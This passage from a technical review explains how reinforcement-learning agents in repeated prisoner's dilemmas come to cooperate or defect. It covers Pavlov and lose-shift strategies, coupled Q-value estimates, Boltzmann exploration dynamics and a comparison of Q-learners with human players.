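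The network in this experiment received only five inputs, which were the last moves of the agent's four neighbours and its own last move. That makes 32 possible situations, so a table of 64 values could represent any policy. Weng and Lee's standard network, with one hidden layer of 96 units, had about 770 adjustable weights. This was more than enough to represent a cooperative policy, so greater size probably made learning easier rather than making new policies possible. All the agents shared this network, so the result may not apply to agents that learn independently.

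*Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020) limited policy complexity directly by restricting how much information policies could use. On this kind of measure, always defect uses no information about the partner, while tit-for-tat uses one bit per round if the partner cooperates half the time. The restriction improved performance in purely cooperative and purely competitive games but not in a game with elements of both. That game involved deception and wasn't a social dilemma, so the study doesn't show whether simpler policies favour defection.

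### Later experiments on memory and observation

More recently, Son and colleagues varied the information agents had about their partners. An agent that sees only its partner's last move has two situations to learn about. If it can also identify each of 31 possible partners, it has 62. In populations of agents that could choose their partners, adding information about partners' identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions at the end of training.

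Son and colleagues explain this by how much each kind of agent has to learn. Cooperative agents attract many partners, and when they can tell those partners apart, they may have to learn to retaliate against each one separately. A defector can benefit from learning to exploit a single victim. Defection is therefore easier to learn, even though both kinds of agent have the same network and information.

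The number of possible situations alone doesn't predict how much agents cooperate. A record of a partner's last ten moves has 1,024 possible forms, but agents that saw such records without identities ended up cooperating about as much as agents that saw only one move. When agents saw both identities and records of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that longer records made agents rely less on identity. An agent could then learn one response to a pattern of behaviour and use it with any partner.

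*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) found that agents cooperated most when they interacted with a moderately sized neighbourhood. A small neighbourhood gives an agent too little information to choose well, while a large one makes the decision harder to learn. More memory can also reduce cooperation in already trained language models, as the title of *The Memory Curse* (2026) indicates, but those models didn't learn the games from scratch.

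Agents with enough memory to reciprocate don't necessarily learn to do so. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, even though they could take in the whole history of a game.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, reached a similar result by changing what agents learned from. In their main experiments, which included versions of Cleanup and Harvest, every agent could see the full state of the game. Agents that learned with PPO from their own rewards alone did worse as a group than the best agents that also considered how well others seemed to be doing. These agents estimated others' success by learning to predict their own rewards and applying the predictions to what they saw others do. They used the estimates only in training and still chose actions from their own observations. Agents that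 saw the whole game could therefore carry out more cooperative policies, but they didn't learn those policies from their own rewards alone.

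## How learners can move from defection to cooperation

Agents that defect early can still learn to cooperate later. The populations in earlier sections did so by choosing their partners, learning at varied rates or training against a mixed pool of partners. Two ordinary Q-learners sometimes manage it without these, in at least two ways. If they remember the last round, they can learn Pavlov, which makes cooperation the best reply. If they have no memory, they can keep drifting back to cooperation because some of their estimates are out of date, but this cooperation is much less secure.

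### From always defect to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues studied Q-learners whose state is both players' last moves. When such a learner plays a copy of itself, three policies are consistent with the Q-values they produce: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. If both players move at random, the resulting Q-values are consistent only with always defect, so a learner that begins with random play will first learn to defect.

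In the running example with γ = 0.9, after random play the learner values defecting at 25 and cooperating at 24 in every state. Suppose the two players then stop exploring and always take the higher-valued action, starting after a round in which both defected. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, the path to Pavlov passes through lose-shift, a policy that cooperates after both players defected and defects otherwise.

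| Policy | What the players do | Q-values that change |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Both defect every round | Defecting after mutual defection |
| Lose-shift | They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Cooperating after mutual defection, and defecting after mutual cooperation |
| Pavlov | Both cooperate every round | Cooperating after mutual cooperation |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the whole path takes 21 rounds, as calculated from the Q-learning formula. At first both players defect and get 1 per round. Their estimate of 25 for defecting came from partners who cooperated half the time, but permanent mutual defection is worth only 10, so the estimate starts to fall. The estimate for cooperating stays at 24 because neither player tries it. After seven rounds, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection has fallen to 23.98, so both players switch to cooperating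 in that state.

They now get 3 each. But in the new state, where both have just cooperated, they still value defecting at 25 and cooperating at 24, so both defect and get 1. This returns them to the state of mutual defection, where they cooperate again. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, their estimate for doing so falls, because they get 1 instead of the 4 they would get if the other player cooperated. After 14 more rounds, the estimate reaches 23.93, below the 24 for cooperating, and the players start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too.

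The learners now play Pavlov. They never visited the two states in which only one player defected, so they still value defecting above cooperating in both. From then on, only the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation changes, and it rises towards 30, the value of cooperating forever.

### Why the starting values matter

The players in this example first cooperate because defection turned out worse than they had estimated, while their estimate for cooperating was still high. This is why the proof requires optimistic starting values. In the running example, its two main requirements are:

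- **Cooperating after mutual defection must start above 10.** This is the value of permanent mutual defection. If the estimate starts lower, the value of defecting never falls below it, and players who don't explore defect forever.
- **Cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 19.5 and 30.** The lower limit is the value of defecting in that state for players who go on alternating. If the estimate starts at 15, for example, the players stay with lose-shift and average 2 per round.

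The proof also requires the value of cooperating after mutual defection to start below 19.5, and the value of defecting after mutual defection to start below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. The values from random play violate both conditions, but the players in the example still reached Pavlov, so the conditions are not strictly necessary.

Learners must also be patient, because Pavlov is consistent with its own Q-values only if γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). In the running example, this is the threshold of 1/2 found earlier.

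Exploration makes the path less reliable. Bertrand and colleagues proved that if exploration and the learning rate α are low enough, the players reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In their simulations, players who chose the lower-valued move 20% of the time never learned to cooperate, even though the dilemma was very mild, with a benefit nine times the cost. In the running example with γ = 0.9, their formulas imply that Pavlov is consistent only if players choose the lower-valued move less than about 10% of the time.

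The researchers also tried a neural network, whose starting values are harder to control. They first trained it against a random partner, which taught it to defect in every state. They then had it play against itself while they gradually reduced exploration. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations, though its intermediate policies differed from those in the proof.

The proof also depends on the players sharing one table of Q-values. When the estimate for defecting falls far enough, both switch to cooperating in the same round, so the first attempt at cooperation succeeds. Learners with separate tables might switch at different times. In the example above, a player who cooperated alone would get 0, and its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection would fall from 24 to 23.85, below its estimate for defecting. It would then go back to defecting, perhaps just before its partner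 tried to cooperate.

### Cooperation without memory

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that independent learners can synchronize their actions even if they have no memory and so can't retaliate. When the benefit of cooperation was large enough, the agents cooperated most of the time, with occasional spells of mutual defection.

The explanation is that an agent updates its two estimates at unequal rates. With epsilon-greedy exploration and ε = 0.1, it takes its preferred action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, so it updates one estimate 19 times as often as the other. This leads to a cycle:

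1. Both agents prefer to cooperate. Each occasionally defects at random and earns 4, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises.
2. One agent's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. Its partner now gets 0 for cooperating and soon defects too.
3. Both get 1 per round, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the earlier period of mutual cooperation.
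4. Cooperating looks better again, and both agents return to it at nearly the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates "spontaneous coupling". Neither agent cooperates with a defector for long, so neither learns how low the resulting reward is.

For agents with equal starting estimates, they showed that this kind of cooperation can survive only if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. This limit is about 0.42 in the running example. At ε = 0.1, their formula implies that the agents prefer to cooperate about 97% of the time. When starting estimates differ, the agents' behaviour is chaotic, but in simulations the agents cooperated about as much on average as the formula predicts.

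Even with little exploration, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, agents that have fully adjusted to mutual defection value defecting at 11.5 and cooperating at 10.5. In the model, which replaces random updates with their averages, such agents never return to cooperation. Coupling can therefore end defection while the agents' estimate for cooperating is still high, but not after it has fallen this far. The simulated agents started with estimates above anything they could earn.

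Changing only how the agents update supports this explanation. An agent that updates both estimates equally fast learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. One way to make the rates equal is to tell the agent after each round what its other action would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza illustrate this with two firms that each choose a high or a low price. A firm always earns more by charging the low price, but both earn more if both charge the high one. Firms that update only the price they charged can settle on the high price, while firms that update both always end up with the low one. (This use of unequal rates is different from the variation in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, where some agents learned faster than others.)

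### Long-lasting cooperation that still ends

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied memoryless agents that explore differently. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent chooses at random, but it chooses the action it estimates to be worse less often as the gap between its estimates grows. With the setting they used, it chooses that action about 12% of the time if the gap is 2, but only about once in 160,000 rounds if the gap is 12.

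The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with γ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01. In one run, one agent began by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 70%. They soon reached almost complete cooperation and maintained it for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed. One agent defected almost all the time for a while, and then both agents' rates of cooperation rose and fell indefinitely.

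The cooperation lasted so long because the agents rarely tried defecting. Steady cooperation raises the estimate for cooperating to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the estimate for defecting is 3, the agent defects about once in 160,000 rounds, and each defection corrects only 1% of the error in the defection estimate. But each correction makes the next one come sooner, and eventually the agent learns that defecting against a cooperator earns a higher reward.

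Until then, another player could exploit an agent without memory, because the agent doesn't respond to its partner's last move. A partner that starts defecting gets 5 per round instead of 3. With the estimates just given, the agent's estimate for cooperating would fall to 3 only after about 800 rounds of exploitation, whereas a Pavlov player would start defecting in the next round.

In Goll and colleagues' model, the only equilibrium for these agents has each of them cooperating about 23% of the time, though someone who saw only the first million rounds would probably think they had learned to cooperate for good. The agents did cooperate before they defected, but they already favoured cooperation when the run began, so it isn't evidence that untrained agents learn to cooperate first. When they instead started out cooperating 50% and 48% of the time, one of them soon defected almost all the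 time.

### Why patience can cause oscillation

The discount factor doesn't change where this equilibrium lies, but it determines whether the agents settle there. With the settings above, they settle if γ is below about 0.75. At higher values, agents that start even slightly differently oscillate around the equilibrium, and above about 0.95 they move away from it.

For an agent with no memory, both actions lead to the same future, so the discount factor γ adds the same amount to the correct value of each. But a higher γ magnifies the effect of changes in reward. If a partner becomes more cooperative and the agent's reward rises by 1 per round, the correct values of both actions rise by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.5 and 5 when γ = 0.8. The agent's estimate for its usual action adjusts much sooner than its estimate for the other. A higher γ therefore creates a larger temporary gap between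 the estimates, and the agent responds as if one action had become better.

Goll and colleagues trace how two agents repeatedly cause such gaps in each other's estimates. Suppose agent 2 defects almost all the time, while agent 1 cooperates about 27% of the time. Agent 2's estimate for cooperating is too low, but as it slowly catches up, agent 2 begins to cooperate more, which raises agent 1's rewards. Agent 1 mostly defects, so its estimate for defecting rises first, and it almost stops cooperating. That lowers agent 2's rewards and its estimate for defecting, so agent 2 cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats.

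The exploration rule also affects what memoryless agents learn in the very long run. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed what happens to agents that ignore future rewards as their exploration becomes extremely rare. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, they always end in defection. A single agent's experiments can end mutual cooperation, but both agents have to experiment in the same round to leave the most stable form of mutual defection. As the exploration rate ε shrinks, simultaneous experiments become far rarer than single ones.

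Under the Boltzmann rule, a high learning rate can make cooperation the long-run outcome in some games, because a few lucky rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to change the agents' preferences. In the running example, Dolgopolov's formula gives defection for any learning rate below 1/3 and allows either outcome above that.

These results are compatible with the cooperation found by Banchio and Mantegazza, who kept the exploration rate fixed and made each update very small. Dolgopolov instead kept the update size fixed and made exploration very rare. A real training run has a limited length and some exploration throughout, so it may not reach the outcome either analysis predicts.

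### What memory and patience add

Patience has a different effect on agents that can respond to each other. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two Q-learners that saw both players' last moves. Each learner had its own table of values, initialized near zero, so the experiment tests the case that the proof about a shared table doesn't cover.

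The agents learned to act much like Pavlov players and cooperated often if they had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Otherwise, they became tolerant of each other's defections, and eventually both always defected. A player that tolerates defection gives its partner little reason to cooperate, so this tolerance can be an early sign that cooperation will break down. More exploration had no consistent effect.

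Ding and colleagues describe a low learning rate as strong memory because old rewards influence the estimates for longer, although the agents saw only one previous round. A low learning rate probably helps because one random defection changes an estimate very little. A high discount factor helps because the punishment for defecting comes a round later. If agents can't see the previous round, they can't punish defection, so a high discount factor can't make cooperation the better choice and may only make learning less stable.

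Independent learners with memory may not settle on one policy. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the agents that Barfuss and Meylahn studied kept switching between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

### A comparison with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often Q-learners reach cooperation in a wider range of games and compared them with people. All the games had payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Combining three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95) gave twelve treatments. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue for another round.

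In the main version, two Q-learners, each with its own table and one round of memory, trained together while gradually exploring less. Training usually stopped once neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds. The researchers then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds and repeated the process with 1,000 pairs per treatment. They ran new experiments with 240 people and took the rest of the human data from earlier studies.

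People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve treatments, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest gap was at R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners 0.35%. The Q-learners cooperated more when R and the discount factor were high, but their cooperation rate never exceeded 60%.

The condition for Pavlov explains only some of this, because meeting it makes mutual Pavlov possible but not likely. With R = 32, defecting on a Pavlov partner gains 18 and loses only 7 in the next round, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter it. With R = 40, the discount factor has to be above 2/3, but the Q-learners almost never cooperated in the treatment with the largest gap, where it was 0.75. With R = 48, it has to be only about 0.09, but the Q-learners hardly cooperated at 0.5.

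People mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger, whereas the Q-learners used Pavlov, tit-for-tat and lose-shift. Lose-shift, the policy halfway along the path that Bertrand and colleagues described, was the Q-learners' most common strategy when R = 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9. Two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round, which helps to explain why the Q-learners' cooperation stayed well below 100% even in favourable conditions.

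Kasberger and colleagues suggest that pairs reach lose-shift when both players' estimates of the value of continuing to defect after mutual defection fall at about the same time. Cooperating after mutual defection then earns R, which reinforces that choice. If exploration ends before the players also learn to cooperate after mutual cooperation, they keep playing lose-shift. The same types of strategy appeared with both more and less optimistic starting values, so optimism seems to matter less when agents explore enough to correct their estimates.

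In treatments with a high R and a high discount factor, more exploration during training made Pavlov more common and lose-shift less common. With about 50 times as much exploration, the Q-learners slightly outperformed people at the highest discount factor when R was 40 or 48. In most other treatments, the extra exploration reduced cooperation or left it near zero. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one made less difference than R or the discount factor.

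When Q-learners changed partners within larger groups, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became common, but people still generally cooperated more than the Q-learners did.

This comparison doesn't show that people learn to cooperate by trial and error faster than Q-learners do. The researchers measured the Q-learners only after training, while the human data include every round played. People also had prior experience and could reason about their partner's intentions, while the Q-learners started from scratch. The researchers don't report what the Q-learners did early in training, so we can't tell whether those that ended up cooperating had defected first.

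### What the routes have in common

The two main routes to cooperation begin in a similar way but depend on different things afterwards.

| | Pavlov, with one round of memory | Coupled estimates, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Why defection stops | Its estimated value falls below that of cooperating | Its estimated value falls below that of cooperating |
| Why cooperation continues | Defecting brings punishment in the next round | Agents update their estimates at unequal rates |
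| Effect of a higher discount factor | Makes the punishment matter more | Can cause oscillation |
| How often agents can choose the lower-valued move (running example, γ = 0.9) | Up to about 10% of the time | Up to about 21% of the time |

Both routes require a high estimate of cooperation's value that survives the period of defection. An agent that stops cooperating also stops learning how badly cooperation does against a defector, so its old estimate can last. The slow learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations similarly kept a tendency to return cooperation while most of the population was learning to defect. Exploration can also renew the estimate, but only if the two agents happen to cooperate at the same time often enough.

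The agents also have to return to cooperation at about the same time. A shared table guarantees this, and coupling makes it likely. Partner choice and mixed training pools make the timing matter less, because an agent that cooperates while most others defect can still find, or learn to recognise, a partner that cooperates in return.

The routes differ most in whether cooperation lasts as the agents' estimates become more accurate. Coupled agents cooperate because they misjudge what defecting would earn, so they stop once they learn the correct values. Pavlov players keep cooperating even with accurate estimates, as long as they are patient enough and rarely make random moves, because cooperating is the best reply to their partner.
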